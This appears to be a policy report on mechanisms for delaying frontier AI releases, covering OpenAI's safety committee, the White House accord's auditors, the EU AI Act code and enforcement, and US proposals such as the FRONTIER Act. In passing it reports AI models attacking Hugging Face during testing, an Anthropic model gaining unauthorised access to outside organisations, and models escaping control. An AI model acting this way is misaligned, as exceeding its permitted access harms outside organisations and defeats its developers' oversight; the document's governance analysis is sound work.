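OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract on the committee's approval right and any important amendments. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to certain larger changes, such as a transfer of control over the company. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

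These terms keep officials informed about the committee's powers, but not necessarily about how it uses them. The California memorandum does not require OpenAI to report when the committee halts a model or approves one over the objections of safety staff. Officials could ask about this at the regular meetings, but the foundation members who must attend are from a different committee.

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue it in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. That makes the committee's power much more durable than an ordinary company policy. OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, but the duty to give notice of changes implies that the foundation may alter that authority. If the foundation tried to weaken it after giving notice, a judge might have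 to decide which provision prevails.

Challenging a decision about one model would be harder. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general, because they can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, could in principle intervene if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win, they would have to show the directors' motives, and the directors' proceedings are confidential. The memorandum does not let California's attorney general halt a release directly.

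### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. But in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Which models were delayed, for how long and why is not public.

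This testimony is the best evidence that a private body has delayed the release of frontier models. It also suggests how the committee influences releases. A company that needs someone's approval must answer that person's questions before launching, so a request for data can delay a model without anyone invoking a formal power. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may respect the committee, or the committee may seldom have asked for anything burdensome.

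OpenAI announced a later delay on 28 September 2026, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns among its researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI still had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont does not mention the committee, so the public evidence suggests that management made the decision.

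### The White House accord

The day after that announcement, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in Washington. The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino describes.

It gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

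| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
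| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, the discomfort of breaking a promise to the President may be enough to make companies meet the deadlines. In October his task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

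Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. None of the published commitments requires a company to delay a model's release until the auditor has reported, or to publish the report. The minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check are not due until a month after the hiring deadline, so in the first weeks there may be little to audit apart from a roadmap.

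Even a completed audit might not cover a particular launch. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the organisation, specifically whether its controls work. OpenAI launched new models three times between early September and mid-November. An auditor who reported once a year could find the company's monitoring sound in general without examining any of those models.

The board committee in the accord also appears weaker than the one OpenAI already has. The accord's committee oversees the other layers and makes sure the company fixes faults, but Mascellino's account mentions no power to halt a release. It would still be a new check for companies that have no such committee. Some important developers are outside the accord, including Microsoft and the Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

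### Whether an auditor should have a veto

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's system for monitoring its agents does not work, and the company plans to launch a new model in April. Under the accord, the auditor would report the fault to the board committee, which should have it repaired. But the company could still launch the model in April and repair the system in June.

A veto would prevent this. It would also make companies take the auditor's questions more seriously, as Kolter's testimony suggests. The companies in METR's pilot could read a worrying report and proceed as planned, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy its committee before launching. An auditor with a veto might also be less inclined than a company's own staff to decide a safety question based on the schedule. In the Hugging Face case, the people who judged that the test could continue worked for the company that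 wanted the results. Customers who assume a tested model has passed would also be right more often.

One objection to giving private auditors a veto is that they would be less accountable than governments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware answer to voters, and exporters can appeal a licence denial, but a private auditor could keep a product from hundreds of millions of people without offering anyone a hearing. The auditor would probably also favour caution, because people would blame it much more readily for a harmful release than for delaying a useful model. Delays can also do harm, as security teams found when they had to wait for GPT-5.6.

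The auditors may not be ready for such a power either. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, did not design its pilot to provide robust accountability, and the accord does not yet give auditors a common standard. A veto could also make audits less informative. METR obtained access to four competing companies under agreements that did not let it delay their products. If it had been able to delay them, the companies would have had reason to show it less or to look for a more lenient evaluator.

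A veto over releases would also miss much of the danger that these reviews have uncovered. METR's warning concerned agents working inside companies, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A company that could not release a model might keep using it internally for longer. Extending the veto to internal use would cover those risks, but it would put an outsider in charge of the company's daily research, and few developers would sign a contract on those terms.

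These objections are weaker against a duty to wait. A company could promise not to launch a model until the auditor has reported on its controls and the board committee has replied in writing. The directors could still overrule the auditor, but could no longer say the warning had reached them too late. The promise would need a deadline for the auditor's report, or a slow auditor could block a release by not finishing. The December commitments contain neither, though each of the six companies could write both into the contract when it hires its auditor.

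## The European code of practice

Four of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors had already agreed to independent testing in Europe. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signing the code is optional, but the law behind it, the AI Act of 2024, binds every company that offers such models in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

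### How the code and the law fit together

The AI Act describes companies' duties in general terms. Some duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that could result from the abilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must assess and reduce this risk, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

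The code spells out how a company can meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show it by other means. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that don't sign can also expect more requests for information. Signing therefore saves a company paperwork but doesn't change which law applies to it.

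The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

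The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### What a signatory must do before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will measure risks and how much risk it will accept. It must then complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market.

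The assessment must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. President Trump's executive order provides for a benchmark of cyber capabilities only. For each danger, the company defines levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. If the risk is too high, the company must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

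The code requires a company to delay the release of a dangerous model, but the company decides when that requirement applies, using criteria it wrote itself. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had the same weakness. But the code also requires the company to justify its criteria and its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

The company must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, and these evaluators cannot depend on the company financially or work under its management. A company can skip outside tests for a danger if the new model is at least about as safe, in that respect, as one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must treat the missing tests as a source of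 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could apply often, because Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

The code requires that evaluators have enough time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. That is somewhat longer than the roughly three working weeks SecureBio spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, though, and evaluators cannot veto a release.

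Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what could invalidate that conclusion, and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test.

The company must also state in its report whether other outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision. The AI Office could therefore learn about a request like the one that limited the launch of GPT-5.6. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

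| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework internally | Two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model poses systemic risk |
| Give the framework to the AI Office | Five business days after approving it |
| Finish the risk assessment, including any outside tests | Before release |
| Give the model report to the AI Office | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
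| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after learning that the model was involved |

A company can use the 15 extra days only if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

Signatories do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Once a signatory has completed its assessment, it can send the report and launch the model the same day. Even so, CSET judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

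### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Article 91 of the EU AI Act now lets the Commission demand documents and information about a model. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets officials request access to the model, including its source code. It does not specify whether an evaluation can take place before release, but The Next Web reported that it can.

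Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules, this access may include the model's weights and everything that the company's employees can use. Officials can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the officials tested. UK AISI has no comparable power.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined under *Article 101*, up to a maximum of 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

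The procedural rules also allow the Commission to order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

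The AI Office needs people who understand frontier models to use these powers well. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

### An example: a model due in January

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model in Europe on 29 January 2027. It sends the AI Office its model report on 4 January, earlier than it has to. Officials find that the company has hardly tested whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.

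They would normally start by asking for the missing results. If the reply was poor, they could consult a board of representatives from the member states, then request access and run their own tests. The Commission could also ask the company to restrict the release. The company might refuse and launch on 29 January, accepting the risk of a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If it sent them on 11 January, the company would have until at least 1 February, three days after the launch, so a fine would come too late to prevent the release.

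The Commission could stop the release in time with an interim order. The rules set no waiting period, so once it had found an apparent breach and an urgent danger, it could in principle bar the model as early as the week of 4 January.

But the company could challenge the order. A weak report is not necessarily a breach on 4 January, because the final version isn't due until the release. The code is also not law, so the Commission would have to show an apparent breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess systemic risk. The company could argue that it had broken no rule before putting the model on the market. It might also question the emergency power, which appears in the Commission's procedural rules but not in Article 93 of the Act.

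If the company instead sent its report on the day of release, officials would probably find the fault only after people had started using the model. With the 15-day extension, the full report might not arrive until 19 February. The Commission could still ask the company to withdraw a hosted model, but that would do little if the company had published the weights.

Any such order would cover only the EU market. The company could still launch the model in the United States on 29 January.

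### A model that Europeans did not get

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, which excluded European as well as British ones. The company did not blame European rules, and its coordination with the US government over wider access suggests that American policy mattered more than the code. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had earlier offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

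An American launch of this kind also limits what the AI Office can learn, because the code does not require a company to submit a model report until it puts the model on the EU market.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major test of its powers concerns the Hugging Face attack and another incident from the summer of 2026, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies involved voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

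Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office had begun enforcing the rules. She said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients. The European Commission said its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the office to systemic risks, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

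Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the attacks affected any organisations in the EU.

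Opening an investigation would not stop either company from releasing a model, but the outcome might affect later releases. Under Article 93, a company can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding. For example, if OpenAI promised to wait for an outside evaluation of its containment before each launch, it would take on a duty that the code does not impose.

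Such a result could take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore asked whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because both incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

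The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply here because the models attacked real organisations. But an accidental escape is hard to call a real-world test, because nobody meant to test the models in those conditions.

The code offers the Commission some further support. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to managing systemic risks during development, both before and after a model reaches the market, and to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. These commitments make it harder for either company to claim that early risks are outside the AI Office's authority. Still, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the lawyers' reading fits the exemption more naturally.

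Even on that reading, test results would still matter once a model is on sale. A company must assess a model's risks before releasing it, and much of the evidence comes from earlier tests. The AI Office could ask after the launch why the company had ignored an escape. A broad exemption would hinder the Commission most before the launch. In the January example, it would strengthen the company's argument that it had not yet broken any rule, and the Commission might have to wait until 29 January to act.

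## Proposals for a standing power to block a release

The European Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market, at least in an emergency. No American law was written to give officials that power, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the episode made federal legislation urgent, because officials had to improvise with legally doubtful powers and gave Anthropic no due process. OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of the House had published proposals in the ten days before the department's order, and a bill followed in July.

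### Anthropic's framework

On 10 June, two days before it received the export order, Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government stop dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology advancing "at a lightning pace". He wanted developers to test frontier models rigorously, as makers of cars, aircraft and drugs must, and wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if the models failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

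The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, they would publish a report on these risks. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company, examine its most capable models and publish a review.

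A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, with their safeguards on, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

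No company would need permission to launch a model. Because the evaluator reviews a periodic report, a company could release a new model between reviews, and a ban might apply only to the next model. This arrangement is weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests, since an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane while the regulator is still preparing its case.

Anthropic offers legislators several ways to restrain the agency, which they could combine. One would require the agency to sue for each remedy, except in emergencies, when it could impose temporary measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Another would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of a model's danger. Officials who thought an evaluator had been too lenient would then have to show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified or rushed. Anthropic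 also wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and developers to have a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. The framework lets the legislature set the number of days for each step.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces with a commentary. Under the plan, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before their public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would decide whether to deploy the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

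Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty.

Public warnings would go well beyond today's voluntary tests, even without a power to block releases, because people would know when a company released a model despite a warning.

Khan objects mainly to the deadline, which creates "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". CAISI would have the least influence when it was busiest. Publicity and lawsuits may discourage a company from ignoring ordinary faults, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline. This seems a sensible compromise, because one short extension would preserve most of the protection that OpenAI's rule gives companies. Without that rule, they could be left like exporters, who have no licence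 while their applications go unanswered.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

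The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and let it license independent verification organisations, private bodies that regularly judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would suspend too many state laws for three years. The draft also leaves unclear what would happen if a verifier found a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for not hiring a verifier, but may not be able to act if the company ignored the verifier's findings.

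On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model.

The bill's prospects in the current Congress are poor. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a majority in the House, and Johnson notes that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

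### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of Office of Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the risk must be present or impending and involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the risk by helping somebody develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

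The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip both, but would have to explain in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts.

The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to give the company the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary's own department would run the hearing.

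Extending the restriction would require a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it without limit by making a new finding each time, so a delay could become an indefinite block.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could cancel it as arbitrary or unlawful. Exporters generally have no such right. But unless the company had a constitutional claim, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, so the company would have the least protection in the first weeks. The public might not know about the dispute, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days.

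Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The power to block a release would depend on someone warning the Secretary in time, because the bill would not require anybody to approve a model before launch. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

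Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. This would limit improvised orders like the one against Fable 5, but it might not have prevented that one. A future Secretary could again cite the risk from foreign military intelligence and deny that the order concerned catastrophic risk. The clause is broad enough that it might also cover informal pressure, such as the request to limit GPT-5.6, but a company that agreed to such a request would be unlikely to sue.

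In return, developers would no longer face new state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The bill sets no end date for this, while the earlier draft limited it to three years. In its framework, Anthropic accepts such a trade only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strictest measures the framework proposes. OpenAI's blueprint would also displace state laws. Khan warns that Congress can cancel those laws in a day, but building a federal system to replace them could take years.

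### Amodei's November plan

By September, Amodei no longer thought better safeguards would be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, Amodei followed this with an "early outline" of a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

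The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Under the proposed law, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026), which it could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

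This rule would delay one internal use of a model, though the company could presumably still sell the model in the meantime. It addresses the risks of internal use, which reviews before release can miss. During the wait, evaluators with access similar to that of employees could watch how the model behaves in other work. Much would depend on how "much stronger" is defined, because a company that made ten small improvements, each below the threshold, might never have to wait.

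Amodei also discussed two ways the government could slow AI development more generally. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and releasing new models until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards a company for developing safeguards sooner. Johnson reports that Amodei thinks a new law could let CAISSI (formerly CAISI) decide when a pause is warranted. But Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

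### Certification in return for legal protection

A government could also reward companies for submitting to review, without forbidding any release. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that obtained a certificate would have some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

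Such a scheme would delay a release only if the company valued the protection more than an early launch. A developer with a large business to lose might wait for its certificate, while a start-up in a hurry to win its first customers might not. A certifier that found a serious danger could refuse the certificate but could not stop the launch.

Bullock warns that auditors chosen and paid by developers will compete to cause the least trouble. Lenient auditing would do more harm under certification, because a certificate would also make it harder for injured people to win compensation. Anthropic's framework opposes giving companies any immunity merely for following the rules, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors". The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed private reviewers, but requires the largest developers to hire them. It protects the reviewers, but not the developers, from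 most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Time limits | Appeal | If the reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four violations | Left to the legislature | Fast court review | The company can launch |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company | CAISI's tests and recommendations | A deadline for CAISI, left to Congress | Not needed, since CAISI cannot block | The company can launch after the deadline |
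| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | A hearing, then a court for final orders | The company can launch, and existing orders lapse |
| Amodei's November plan | Possibly CAISSI | Whether safeguards match the model's abilities | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Not settled | Not settled |
| Voluntary certification | The company | A private certifier's review | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the scheme | The company can launch without legal protection |

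None of the proposals with a settled answer copies export licensing, evidently to avoid a system in which an overworked office could hold up the industry by doing nothing.

### A disputed test under two schemes

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on day 31. On day 20, testers report that the model helped them with a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the information is already in textbooks. That reply matters because the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly accessible information.

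Suppose first that Congress has adopted OpenAI's blueprint with a deadline of 30 days, and that CAISI received the model on day 1. On day 20, CAISI recommends a stronger filter and starts an experiment to find out whether the model gives users more help than textbooks do. The experiment is still unfinished on day 30. The company launches the model on day 31 without the filter and publishes CAISI's warning alongside its own reply. If the experiment later shows that the testers were right, CAISI can say so, but the company still decides whether to change or withdraw the model.

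Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's verification organisation makes the same discovery on day 20. If it concludes the risk is imminent, it must inform the Commerce Secretary by day 23. The Secretary gives the company a chance to add the filter. The company refuses, and on day 27 it receives a provisional order barring the launch.

The company requests a hearing on day 30, so the Secretary must decide by day 60. If the Secretary decides on day 60, the provisional order lapses on day 67 unless the Secretary issues a final order first. If the Secretary never decides, the provisional order lapses on day 72, when the 45 days run out.

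Suppose the Secretary rejects the textbook argument and issues a final order on day 65. The company sues the next day, and the court must set a schedule by day 76. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it, and it can last until day 155 without renewal. The company could end the dispute much sooner by adding the filter, because the Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed.

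The same test result therefore causes no delay under the blueprint but could cause a delay of about four months under the bill. For an ordinary model, the blueprint would cause more delay, because it would send every highly capable model through an evaluation, while the bill would let a company launch as soon as it had published its report on the model.

The example also assumes that the Secretary can call the danger imminent. If the evidence showed only that the model might be dangerous, a court could find that the evidence did not meet the bill's standard. The company would then have lost months of sales over a danger the government could not establish. If the Secretary decided not to act because the evidence was too weak, the launch would go ahead on day 31 under either scheme.

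### Objections and replies

President Trump feared that government reviews would make America lose its lead over China. An order under the FRONTIER Act would affect one company's model, so that company's American competitors would probably benefit first. The objection is stronger against Amodei's speed limit, which would slow every American developer with each new generation of models while Chinese developers continued at their own pace. Amodei shares the concern, and writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls in place while seeking an agreement with China on safety. He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, though a hotline doesn't oblige anyone to wait. Until China accepts limits of its own, the plan depends on America having a large enough lead to give some of it up.

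Fixed thresholds can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model is ten times as high as Anthropic's, and officials could raise it but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Raising it would make sense if ordinary companies began training harmless models with that much computing power. But if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less, the law would not cover the new models until Congress changed it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and possibly moving to thresholds based on what models can do. That is the better approach, although a test of abilities is harder to apply than a count of operations.

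A more serious doubt is whether the government has the skill to use such a power. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that agencies must compete with AI companies for the few people who understand the subject. Hiring from those companies would solve part of the problem but create conflicts of interest. Bullock replies that expertise takes years to build, so Congress should start before an emergency. Khan adds that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly instead of creating an industry of private evaluators. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

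These are good reasons to build up the reviewers, but they do not show that officials are ready to block models now. OpenAI would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI was ready, and Anthropic says legislators could start with lighter rules. The FRONTIER Act does not require reviewers to be ready first. The Secretary would have to apply published methods before making a formal finding only if such methods existed. The Secretary could also overrule the official in charge of AI security.

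Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case for all of these plans. An emergency order could stop a developer from publishing the weights, and would also cover modified versions of the model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy, so it would have to be issued before publication. Yet the bill lets developers publish their report on a model at the moment of release, and developers below the top tier do not need a verification organisation, which might give an earlier warning. OpenAI's blueprint would at least require a government test of the most capable models before release, but the tester could not stop the developer from publishing the weights the next day. A law could close this gap by combining the blueprint's compulsory test with the bill's emergency power, though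 it would have little power over a developer in China.

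## Whether such delays are legitimate

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company ordered to hold back a model would get a hearing and could challenge a final order in court. Anthropic had no such assurances when it received the export order in June 2026, and neither did OpenAI when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Whether a delay is wise is a separate question from whether officials imposed it fairly. A delay is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people it affects have good reason to accept it even when they disagree with the decision.

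### Seven tests

Anthropic responded to the order by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Few people would object, but these words are hard to apply to a particular case. Seven narrower questions are easier to answer:

- Legal authority: did a law, or the company's free agreement, give the outsider this power?
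- Public standard: could a developer find out in advance what would lead to a delay?
- Evidence: did the company learn what the evidence was and get a chance to answer it?
- Equal treatment: did the same rule apply to competitors with similar models?
- Time limit: did the delay end on a fixed date unless somebody made a new decision?
- Reasons: did the outsider explain the decision, publicly where secrecy allowed?
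- Appeal: could the company take the dispute to somebody who had not made the decision?

Not every delay has to pass all seven tests. They matter more the harder it is for a company to refuse, so an adviser whom the company can ignore needs no statute. In an emergency, officials may have to act first and explain a week later.

| Case | Legal authority | Public standard | Evidence | Equal treatment | Time limit | Reasons | Appeal |
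|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export licences, 1990s | Statute, constitutionality disputed | Disputed | Partly | Same rules for all exporters | 90 days, then none | As far as secrecy allowed | Mostly inside the government |
| American review of the bird flu papers | Not needed for advice | None | Yes | Both papers reviewed | None | Published | None, but the board reconsidered |
| Testing agreements | Consent | None | Yes | Only companies that sign | None stated | Given privately | Not needed |
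| Thirty-day review | Consent | Secret | Unclear | Open models left out | 30 days | Not required | None |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | None | Disputed | Disputed | None | Brief | Very limited |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Consent, disputed | None | Yes on safeguards, unclear on customers | Unclear | None | None published | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Agreement with state officials | Partly | Yes | One company | None | Private | None known |
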